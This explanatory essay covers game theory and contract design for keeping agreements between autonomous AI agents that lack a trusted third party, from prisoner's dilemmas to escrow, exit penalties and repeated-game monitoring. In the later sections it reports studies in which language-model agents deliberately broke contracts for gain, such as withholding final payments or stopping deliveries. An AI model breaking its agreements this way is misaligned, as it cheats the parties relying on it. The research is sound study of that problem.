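# Enforcing agreements among self-interested autonomous agents without a trusted third party

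## Why agreements between self-interested agents need enforcing

An autonomous agent is a computer program that decides and acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its owner, without asking for approval at every step. Many current agents run on large language models and can search, write, bargain and pay. Agents with different owners can often do things for each other that neither could do as easily alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Virtual Agent Economies*: one robot pays another that is already on the spot to take over a task; two personal assistants seek the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way is compensated. They expect such trade to run at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight.

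In dealings like these, at least one agent could usually do even better by taking what the other gives and giving nothing back. Enforcement is whatever makes keeping the agreement the better choice, or the only one. People often rely on a trusted third party for this, such as a court or a marketplace operator, which is outside the agreement and which all parties trust to observe, judge or enforce it honestly. Without a trusted third party, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to breaking it and facing the consequences.

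### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of the difficulty. Two players each choose to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it) without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
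| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Both players reason this way and defect, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated. A party's temptation is what it gains immediately by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, which here is 3 − 2 = 1.

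Suppose that the players talk first and both promise to cooperate. The payoffs are the same as before, so each still gains 1 by defecting. The promise also carries no information, because a player who plans to defect has every reason to make it too. If the other player believes it and cooperates, the defector gets 3 instead of 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the players of this game already have complete information, so better understanding or communication would not help. They lack a way to make a promise credible. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

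The dilemma disappears if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets a payoff of 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, the commitment must be conditional. A player whose opponent will cooperate whatever happens still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits John Nash with proposing equilibrium in 1951 as a general solution concept for games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, since in every other cell at least one player gains 1 by switching.

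### A job between two agents

In commerce, one side usually moves first. Suppose a buyer agent agrees to pay a seller agent 10 for a research report that is worth 15 to the buyer. A good report costs the seller 6 to produce, say in computing time and access to data, while a worthless one costs it nothing. If both keep the agreement, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 4.

| Order | Both keep the agreement | The party that moves last defects | Temptation |
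|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays first | buyer 5, seller 4 | buyer −10, seller 10 | 6, for the seller |
| Buyer pays last | buyer 5, seller 4 | buyer 15, seller −6 | 10, for the buyer |

A buyer that can work out the first row will not pay in advance, and a seller that can work out the second will not start, so neither gets any of the joint gain of 9. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lists this risk to whoever bears its costs first, which economists call the hold-up problem, among the obstacles to cooperation between self-interested agents. Reversing the order only shifts the temptation to break the agreement to the other side. Swapping simultaneously does not solve the problem in general, because two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair exchange of digital goods.

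In a one-off deal, the seller cannot rely on a threat that would leave it worse off if carried out. Suppose the buyer pays last and the seller announces that, if no money arrives, it will send the report to the buyer's competitors, at a cost of 2 to itself and 12 to the buyer. A buyer that believes this pays, since paying leaves it 5 and refusing leaves it 15 − 12 = 3. Good work, payment and the unused threat together form a Nash equilibrium. But if the buyer refuses anyway, the seller has already spent its 6, and carrying out the threat would cost it another 2 and gain it nothing. The seller will therefore not carry it out, and a buyer that foresees this does not pay.

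The stricter notion of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats of this kind. It is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing at any point, including points reached only after a breach, so the parties would carry out every threat in it. The distinction also matters when agents meet repeatedly. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever are in subgame-perfect equilibrium if they value the future enough, but two players who each copy the other's last move are not.

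### Hidden actions and hidden state

The calculation so far assumes that the buyer can recognize good work. Often the buyer sees only the report and cannot tell whether the seller checked each figure or made some up. Game theorists call this hidden action, because one party cannot observe the other's conduct directly and must infer it from results. The inference is unreliable, since careful work can contain an error and careless work can turn out to be correct.

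The problem is much older than software. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, mentions the voter who sells a vote in a secret election and the employee who agrees not to steal from the inventory. He suggests basing the bargain on something observable, even if it is not what the parties care about. The briber pays if the election is won, and the employer treats a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft. But other influences also affect the observable result, so an honest party will sometimes be penalized for bad luck.

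An agent's state can also be hidden. This includes its goals, its owner's instructions and its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that people who deploy agents might claim to be running one kind of agent while using another. Questions about state and conduct need separate evidence. For example, a seller's perfect record on past jobs does not show what instructions it will have for the next one, and proof of which program is running does not show whether that program did this job well.

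Human contractors also conceal their intentions, but each is a single person. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) observes that an AI can run in several copies at once, and that people can wipe its memory or read its code. An owner can also edit an agent between deals, restart it from an earlier saved state, or overrule it. Each of these powers weakens an ordinary promise. If other agents shut out one offending copy, the other copies can keep trading, perhaps as Sybil identities (many identities that one party controls and passes off as independent). An edited agent might not keep the promises it made before the edit, and a restarted one may not remember making them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists modification after inspection as one difficulty for agreements that rely on agents reading each other's code.

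A program's owner decides whether it runs and in what version, so a penalty that falls on the program alone deters very little. To be effective, a penalty has to affect something the owner values, such as money or future business.

The same properties also give agents options that people do not have. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss agents that read each other's programs before acting, and agents that meet copies of themselves. Decision theories disagree about whether an agent should defect against its own copy. The agent can expect the copy to choose as it does, so evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect given that one performs it, recommends cooperation. Causal decision theory, which counts only the act's effects, still recommends defection. Agents that different firms have built and instructed differently cannot assume that they will choose alike, so the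 ordinary argument for defection still applies to them.

### Why courts and platforms may be missing

Courts can usually enforce agreements between people because they can identify a person and reach that person's assets. Platforms can do it because they control access to customers and tie accounts to something hard to replace, such as the retained transaction histories, verified payment instruments and business credentials mentioned in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026).

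An agent that a registered company runs on an established marketplace may have both courts and a platform to enforce its agreements, and its designer should consider whether a substitute is needed before building one. Courts are of little use when the owner is unknown or abroad, or when the claim is too small to justify a lawsuit, such as a payment of 10. *AgentCity* (2026) argues that identity, reputation and legal enforcement are all inadequate for agents that may be pseudonymous, temporary or cross-jurisdictional. There is no platform to rely on when agents trade over open networks that anyone can join under a new name. Speed is also a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value commitments, but acknowledges that these can undo a bad agreement only at human speed.

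### Four sources of enforcement

The rest can come from four sources, whose effects are easiest to see in the job where the buyer pays first and the seller's temptation is 6.

One reason for a seller to keep an agreement is that cheating can lose it future jobs. If the buyer never again hires a seller that cheats, the seller loses 4 on each later job. Losing two jobs therefore outweighs the gain from cheating, provided that the seller counts on getting them and does not mind the wait. Schelling thought that many agreements hold for this reason alone.

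Collateral can deter cheating even when the agents won't deal with each other again. The seller locks up a sum in advance and forfeits it if it cheats. Any sum above 6 removes the gain from cheating, as long as every breach is detected. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes such stakes, with an independent AI overseer verifying that the agent acted maliciously or negligently before the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. The hard part of the scheme is replacing that overseer, which is itself a trusted third party.

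A designer can also remove the option to defect. If a program holds the buyer's 10 and releases it when a fixed condition is met, the buyer can no longer withhold it after good work, which removes the temptation of 10. Someone or something must still establish that the condition has been met.

Finally, agents that had no part in the deal can punish a known cheat by refusing to trade with it, so the cheat risks losing much more than its partner's business. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes rapidly blocking agents that breach trust, and ties this to a persistent identity for each agent. Without persistent identities, agents can't tell whom to block. The punishers must also be willing to turn down profitable trade, and each may prefer to leave that to the others.

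Dafoe and colleagues sort commitment devices, which compel an agent to fulfil a commitment, along similar lines. "Soft" devices change the consequences of the agent's actions, and "hard" devices remove some of its options. Lost business, forfeited collateral and punishment by others are soft. Dafoe and colleagues also separate unilateral devices, which one agent can set up by itself, from multilateral ones such as legal contracts, which need the consent of several. They think unilateral conditional commitments are the hardest to construct, because the agent has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Yet the prisoner's dilemma calls for a conditional commitment. They list four kinds of social infrastructure for commitment: reputation, delegation to a central planner, contracts and hardware. Delegation needs a trusted party, which is missing here. Contracts without a central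 authority could, they suggest, use cryptography, trusted hardware and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, but the parties must then trust the code and the hardware.

### Schelling on commitment

The idea that an agent can gain by giving up an option comes from Schelling's essay on bargaining. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but nobody will believe him if he merely says he will go no higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the idea to assistants that bargain for their users, using the starker example of a driver who throws the steering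 wheel out of the car so that the oncoming driver has to swerve.

Schelling himself recognized that the seller could defeat the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment binds only to the extent that the people who could undo it are out of reach, and for a software agent those people include its owner. One of Schelling's examples closely fits software agents. A bargaining agent gains power when its instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see this. Fixed instructions that the other side cannot verify will not convince it.

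According to Schelling, an agreement needs a promise whenever it "leaves any incentive to cheat", and the other party must hold the power to release the promisor. He notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Without that right, a corporation could not borrow or sign a contract, because it could break its word without penalty. A contractor with no assets to pay damages, or no audience before which to pledge its reputation, may be unable to strike a bargain at all. An anonymous agent with an empty account is in the same position.

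The ability to make binding commitments can also be used to make threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is impossible or significantly costly, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. This definition covers hostile actions as well as friendly ones, and the report warns of extortion and of mistaken commitments that no human can stop in time.

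### The order of the designer's decisions

The designer first sets terms that make a breach recognisable, because a breach that nobody can recognise cannot be penalised. The designer then asks whether the parties will deal again often enough, and see each other's conduct clearly enough, for the loss of future business to outweigh the gain from breaking the agreement. If not, the parties can lock up money, either as escrow (the payment, held until a stated condition is met) or as a bond (a party's own money, forfeited for a breach). They then need to settle who decides disputes about quality.

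If the agents can read each other's programs, they can write conditional commitments into them, but these give little assurance until each agent can prove which program it is running. The designer then has to find out whether outsiders will punish a breach, and whether an offender can escape punishment by returning under a new name. The designer can choose a combination of enforcement methods and test it with real agents only after answering these questions. Each of these decisions leaves the parties relying on something, such as a judge, a piece of code, a chip or a register of names, and the designer needs to know what it is before committing money to it.

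## Writing terms whose breach can be recognised

"A good research report for 10" may be enough of an agreement between two people who know each other, but for the buyer agent and the seller agent it leaves open what counts as good, when the report is due, and what happens if the seller's data source shuts down before delivery. The seller can deliver two pages of guesswork and claim to have kept the agreement, or the buyer can receive excellent work and claim that the seller broke it.

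### The parts of a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p) between three agents and a proposition. The debtor x owes something to the creditor y, and the discharge condition p must become true for the debtor to have kept its word. The context group G contains both agents, and its norms apply to the commitment. The research job consists of two commitments, since the seller owes the buyer a report and the buyer owes the seller money. In the buyer's commitment, p is the conditional "if the report arrives by noon in the agreed form, the buyer pays 10 by one o'clock".

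Singh insists that p be evaluated objectively. A promise may refer to somebody's opinion, but that makes it a different promise. In his example, committing to make the sky green differs from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Likewise, "an accurate report" differs from "a report that the buyer considers accurate", which lets the buyer decide whether it has to pay. In Singh's scheme, the context group also acts as the court of appeals when debtor and creditor disagree. Two agents with no trusted third party have no such court, so they have to settle more of the possible disputes in the wording of p.

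Singh lists six operations on a commitment. An agent can create it, discharge it by making the promised condition p true, or cancel it. The creditor or the group can release the debtor. Delegation moves the debt to a new debtor, and assignment moves the claim to a new creditor. The terms should state who may do each of these and when, because an agent could use any gap as an excuse. For example, a seller that has passed the job to a subcontractor may argue that the subcontractor now owes the report.

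Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish commitments to achieve a state from commitments to maintain one. A promise to deliver a report is the first kind, and without a deadline nobody can ever show that the seller has broken it. A promise to keep the buyer's question confidential is the second kind. The seller can break it at any moment, so someone would have to watch throughout to be sure of detecting a breach.

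Even honest agents can disagree about what they owe. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2009) trace this to agents sending messages without waiting for each other and therefore observing different things. Suppose the buyer cancels at 11:58 while the report is on its way. The buyer then believes it owes nothing, and the seller believes it has earned 10. Their remedy combines exact meanings for the operations, message patterns that implement them, and weak constraints on how agents behave. For a single job, a simpler precaution is to name one log whose timestamps count.

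### Observable and verifiable terms

Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if whoever enforces the agreement can also establish it. Without a trusted third party, the enforcer may be only a program that holds the money.

| Possible term | Can the buyer observe it? | Can a program verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The report arrives before noon | Yes | Yes, from the agreed log |
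| Each figure comes with a quotation found in the cited document | Yes | Yes, if the document is available |
| The figures are correct | In part | Not in general |
| The report is worth 15 to the buyer | Yes | No |
| The seller spent 6 on the work | No | No |

A program can verify only the first two terms, and neither is what the buyer wants. Suppose the seller is paid whenever the check passes, and the cheapest worthless report that passes costs the seller k. Good work earns the seller 10 − 6 = 4 and the worthless report earns it 10 − k, so the temptation to cheat, measured by the extra profit, is 6 − k. Checking only the time of arrival leaves k at 0 and the temptation at 6. If convincing quotations cost 2 to assemble without doing the research, the temptation falls to 4. It disappears only when passing the check with a worthless report costs as much as doing the job. A designer should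 therefore judge a proposed term by how much it would cost to satisfy dishonestly. If every check the parties can afford is too easy to fool, they need someone to judge quality.

### Gaps in the terms

A contract cannot provide for everything. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by treating a contract as a test that gives 1 to every complete sequence of events that satisfies the contract and 0 to every other. The parties comply if their joint behaviour passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε allows for bad luck and equals 0.05 in the paper's experiments.

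On this definition, a contract can be incomplete in two ways. It may be underspecified, so that many different actions pass the test. For example, a contract for twenty market figures that does not name the markets lets the seller pick the twenty that are easiest to find. A contract may also become impossible to satisfy in unforeseen circumstances, such as when the only data provider goes offline, and it then gives the parties no guidance.

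The usual repair is a contingency clause, such as "if the provider is offline at nine, the deadline moves to the next day". The clause helps only if both sides can tell whether the provider was offline. In the catering contracts that Sajja and colleagues simulate, customer and supplier both see payments and deliveries, but only the supplier sees its stock, its current ingredient prices and what has spoiled. A clause that excuses short deliveries after spoilage would therefore depend on the supplier's own report, while one that cuts the next payment after a short delivery uses only facts that both sides can see.

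### Payments conditioned on conduct

Once the parties can recognise a breach, their contract can require a payment for it. For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Both players could sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays t to the other.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3 − t. If the other defects, cooperating yields t, because the defector has to pay. Defecting then yields 1, since the two payments cancel. Cooperation is the better reply in both cases exactly when t is greater than 1, which is the temptation. With t = 1.5 the table becomes:

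| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both players now cooperate, and nobody pays anything. Each has a reason to sign, since it expects a payoff of 2 with the contract and 1 without it. If only half of defections are recognised, the expected payment for defecting is t/2, so t must exceed 2. Larger payments can therefore make up for poor recognition, as long as the defector has the money.

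Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built such payments into games for agents that learn by trial and error, and tested them in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. The agents were not language models, and the work is now part of the subject's history. Its first version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), works through a prisoner's dilemma with the same payment of 1.5. It also proves that if the range of possible contracts is rich enough and deviations are detectable, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with voluntary contracts maximises the agents' total reward. The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The game itself makes the transfers, so an agent can decline a contract but cannot break one it has accepted.

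Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) avoid defining a breach by having players commit in advance to give each other a share of whatever they earn. In the dilemma above, a player that defects earns 1 more and its partner earns 2 less. If each player keeps a share s of its own earnings and receives 1 − s of the other's, a defector gains s and loses 2(1 − s), so cooperation is dominant when s is below 2/3. In Willis and colleagues' version, cooperation is worth 3 to the partner, and the limit rises to 3/4.

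With more players, the limit depends on whose choices affect whom. In a three-player version where each cooperator's 3 is split equally between the other two, players may keep at most 3/5. If each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle, they can keep up to 3/4, provided each shares only with the player whose choice affects it.

In the research job, this method again raises the problem of verification. A good report costs the seller 6 and gives the buyer 15. If each keeps a share s of its own result and gives the rest to the other, the seller prefers good work when 15(1 − s) > 6s, which means s must be below 5/7. But only the buyer knows the report is worth 15 to it, and it gains by understating that value. Sharing rewards suits cases where earnings arrive in an account that both parties can see. Willis and colleagues leave open how to make the sharing binding.

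### Pricing exit instead of forbidding it

A promise that was sensible when agents signed a contract may become wasteful when circumstances change. Binding contracts do not allow for this, and Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, consider contingency clauses often impractical. Their alternative is the leveled commitment contract, which lets either party leave at any time, for any reason, by paying the other an agreed penalty.

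Suppose the seller's cost will be 6 with probability 0.7 or 40 with probability 0.3, and the seller learns which only after signing. The expected cost is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 40 = 16.2, but the report is worth only 15 to the buyer, so no price makes a fully binding contract attractive to both sides. Suppose instead that the contract sets a price of 10, due on delivery, and lets the seller leave for a fee of 5. The seller delivers and earns 4 if the cost is 6, and pays the fee and loses 5 if the cost is 40. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3, and the buyer gains 5 either way. Because the fee equals what the buyer would have gained from delivery, the seller leaves only when the report would cost more than 15 to produce.

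Sandholm and Lesser prove in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* that exit penalties can make a contract worthwhile for every party when no fully binding contract is. Exit penalties also help when agents cannot inspect each other, because a seller that leaves has to prove only that it paid the penalty, whereas a clause excusing the seller when its costs rose above 15 would require proof of those costs.

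Agents may still decide strategically whether to exit. Suppose the buyer can also leave, for a fee of 4, and the seller suspects that it is about to. The seller then has a reason to wait, because it would collect 4 instead of paying 5. If both wait, they may stay in a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser (2002), in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting*, report that leveled commitment raises every party's expected payoff despite this behaviour. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, show that different exit procedures yield the same expected total welfare once the parties have chosen the best price and penalties for each, though this fails for agents that are not risk neutral. None of this helps against a seller that leaves without paying, so the fee must be secured with money.

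### Contracts that language models negotiate

Language models can both choose among terms and write them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, from July 2026, tests how the form of the terms affects the result. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. One player begins with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green. A player that reaches the opposite corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. Otherwise it scores nothing.

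The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them each player can finish alone, on another 20 each needs exactly two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40 only one player needs help. In the main version, players cannot swap chips immediately. They can only promise to spend chips on a later move by the partner, and they can break that promise. GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models were told to be selfish, and each played against a copy of itself.

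Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- In the code version, they agreed which squares each would pay for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turned the agreement into a structured record, and both players had to accept the record before it took effect. The game then made each transfer automatically.
- In the natural-language version, the negotiation itself remained the contract, and the judge read it at every move to decide whether it covered that move.
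- In the points version, players promised each other up to 20 points on reaching the goal, and the game deducted them at the end.

| Average over six models, all boards | No contract | Code | Natural language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Games in which both players finish | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Joint reward when players can swap chips at once | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

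On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Code contracts appear to help mainly with promises about the future, since the gain from using one shrank from 0.12 to 0.03 when players could exchange chips immediately (last row of the table).

The gains varied widely between models. Joint reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82 for the smaller Qwen model, from 0.66 to 0.90 for the larger one and from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for the other three, which had already done well. Contracts also protected a player from an unreliable partner. On mutually dependent boards, when GPT-4.1 moved first against the smaller Qwen model, it averaged 0 points without a contract and 54 with a code contract. When the smaller Qwen model moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises.

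Natural-language contracts seem to have failed because players treated an incomplete agreement as a complete one, rather than because the terms were vague. The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, though this check does not cover moves it may have wrongly refused. Players secured about 2.6 squares per game under both natural-language and code contracts, which was not quite enough to finish. Under natural-language contracts, however, they proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under code contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code contracts.

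The points version is closest to the side payments above. It did little to raise joint reward, probably because it rewards a player for the partner's success without obliging that player to pay for any particular square. However, players who controlled the last squares before the goal broke fewer of their promises there, 21%, down from 30%. The terms were often lopsided, with only one side receiving any points under the contract on 39% of the boards where only one player needed help.

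CT-Bench measures how much good terms help once somebody enforces them. The judge and the game program together acted as a trusted third party. They interpreted the contract, moved the chips, and gave a score of zero to any player that could not supply a chip it owed. The study ran most models only once per board, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Contracts that agents can break

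Sajja and colleagues tested three of the newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on unenforced contracts. Their evaluation suite, ContractSim, has a customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. The two then carry out the contract over eleven weeks, alternating payment and production, and cannot renegotiate it. In some of the six environments, the caterer faces changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries.

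The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the three models tested, also translated each contract into a test of the kind described above, and a manual check found no errors. This suggests that agents can bargain freely in words and still agree on terms a program can check, at least when the rules require them to state prices, quantities and dates explicitly, as they did here.

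The terms themselves were weaker. Only 77.4% of the contracts had at least a 95% chance of being satisfiable, and 15.1% left a party worse off than it would have been without a deal. Most of these problems arose where supply was unpredictable. In one such environment, only 3 of the 9 pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and a simple program that made gradual concessions did better. The models rarely added contingency clauses on their own. When instructed to, they added more, but this hardly improved the chance that the parties could fulfil the contract.

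Sajja and colleagues separated performance from negotiation by writing 180 contracts themselves and having the models carry them out in 4,860 games. One opponent was a program that kept the contract until it saw the other side break it. Against this program, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 41.7% of its games as supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16.1%. As customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games, although it complied in 83% of individual turns. It typically paid on time until it had received all the goods, then withheld the final payment. The party that moves last has an incentive to do this, and it earned the model about 6% more than an honest customer would have received.

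Unclear or impossible terms do not explain these breaches. In the unpredictable environments, the models defected about as often when the chance of being able to comply was 95% as when it was 55%. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. In one case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped because forfeiting the payments was cheaper than delivering.

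Theory predicts much of this, because the models were instructed to maximise their own utility and had no reason to expect further business. When Sajja and colleagues prohibited unilateral defection or told the models that they would deal with the same party again, defection fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models' earnings also fell. An owner therefore earns less by making its agent honest, and the other party usually cannot see which instructions the owner has chosen.

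## Deterring breach through future dealings when evidence is noisy

Two agents that expect to keep doing business may not need a judge, deposit or special code, because a seller that cheats can lose later jobs. Whether that loss outweighs the 6 it would gain by cheating depends on how many later jobs it can expect and how reliably the buyer notices cheating.

### The folk theorem and grim trigger

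In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice in every round. According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about later rounds can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is feasible if some pattern of actions produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could get without an agreement.

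The simplest strategy that achieves this is grim trigger. A player keeps the agreement until somebody breaks it, and from then on acts as if there were none. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, give the condition under which this works when players see every breach. Let v be what a player earns per round by keeping the agreement, M the most it can earn in any round, and n what it earns per round once the agreement has collapsed. No player gains by a breach if

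δ ≥ (M − v) / (M − n).

Here δ is the continuation probability, the chance that the parties deal again, or equivalently the weight a player puts on the next deal. The threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, and (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6 for the seller that receives its 10 in advance.

The buyer's threat to stop hiring is credible. After a breach, the seller expects no further business and would cheat again if hired, so the buyer does better by not hiring it.

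The folk theorem does not determine the terms. Any price between 6 and 15 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and patient agents can sustain any of them. The price affects how patient the seller must be. At a price of p the threshold is 6/p, so it falls to 0.5 at a price of 12 and rises to 0.86 at a price of 7. A buyer can therefore make a seller more reliable by paying more than the minimum the seller would accept.

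These thresholds apply only to agents that look ahead. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents that only predict the other's next action and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the one-off game, which in the research job means no trade. Under the paper's assumptions, agents that infer the other's whole strategy and compare long-term plans end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang's simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, matched both predictions. Because permanent refusal to deal is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, foresight makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

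### Imperfect detection

Suppose the buyer notices cheating only with probability q, the detection probability, and never accuses an honest seller. An honest seller can expect a total of V = 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which is 4/(1 − δ). If it cheats once, it gains 6 now and loses the rest of the relationship, worth δV, with probability q. Honesty is the better choice if

6 ≤ qδ × 4/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ 6/(6 + 4q).

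| Detection probability q | Lowest sufficient δ | Further jobs expected at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 15 |

The last column is δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying it by q and by the profit of 4 gives 6 in every row. A buyer that expects to place many orders can therefore check less. If it examines one report in ten at random, and the examination never fails, q is 0.1, which is enough to deter a seller that expects fifteen more jobs.

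### False alarms

Checks also flag good work. Let f, the false-alarm rate, be the probability that the buyer's check raises an alarm about an honest report. Under grim trigger, the honest seller keeps its customer after each job only with probability 1 − f, so its expected total satisfies V = 4 + δ(1 − f)V, which gives

V = 4 / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

Cheating now raises the chance of an alarm from f to q. The seller stays honest if 6 ≤ δ(q − f)V, and substituting for V gives

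δ ≥ 6 / (6 + 4q − 10f).

With q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Honest sellers suffer the greater harm. At δ = 0.9, an honest seller's expected total falls from 40 to 4/0.145 = 27.6, because a false alarm eventually ends the relationship. The buyer's expected total falls from 50 to 34.5.

Cheating earns 10 per job and honest work earns 4, so honesty can pay only if a cheat triggers alarms more than 2.5 times as often as an honest seller. If 10f is at least as large as 4q, no δ below 1 is enough to deter cheating. A check that catches a tenth of bad reports and flags a twentieth of good ones has a ratio of only 2, so it cannot support the agreement under these payoffs, however long the parties expect to deal.

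### Price wars of limited length

Punishing a false alarm forever is wasteful if a shorter punishment would also deter cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem for a cartel whose members secretly choose how much to produce. All members see the market price, but a low price can result from weak demand as well as from cheating. In the model, the firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger. They then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

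No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand triggers every price war. The firms must fight these wars anyway, because a threat they waived whenever demand was weak would not deter cheating. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) explains that a lower trigger price makes wars rarer but also makes cheating safer, while longer wars deter cheating more effectively but reduce profits more.

In the research job, again with δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, suppose the buyer skips a fixed number of jobs after an alarm. Skipping five is not quite enough to deter cheating. Skipping six is enough, and it raises the honest seller's expected total from 27.6 to 33.0.

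Greater patience (a higher δ) cannot remove the remaining loss. To deter breach, an alarm must cost the seller at least 6/(δ(q − f)), and an honest seller bears that cost with probability f on every job. Even with the best possible boycott, an honest seller's average profit is at most 4 − 6f/(q − f) = 3.33 per round for any δ. Raising this limit requires better evidence or a less wasteful punishment.

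Real players may not fine-tune their punishments this way. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory experimentally and found some support for it, but permanent price wars described the behaviour better than temporary ones.

### Continuation values under public signals

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for analysing agreements enforced through future dealings when the signals are public, meaning that all parties see them. The method assigns each possible signal a continuation value, which is the total a party can expect from the next round on. These values support an action today if today's payoff plus the discounted average of the continuation values equals the total promised to the party, and the party cannot increase that sum by acting differently.

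No court enforces these promised values, so the parties must deliver them through later play, which is subject to the same conditions. A set of values is self-generating if the parties can support every value in it using only continuation values from the same set. Every value in such a set is an equilibrium value.

The set {0, 27.6} is an example for the research job. The value 27.6 comes from good work today, followed by 27.6 if there is no alarm and 0 if there is one:

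4 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 27.6 + 0.05 × 0) = 27.6.

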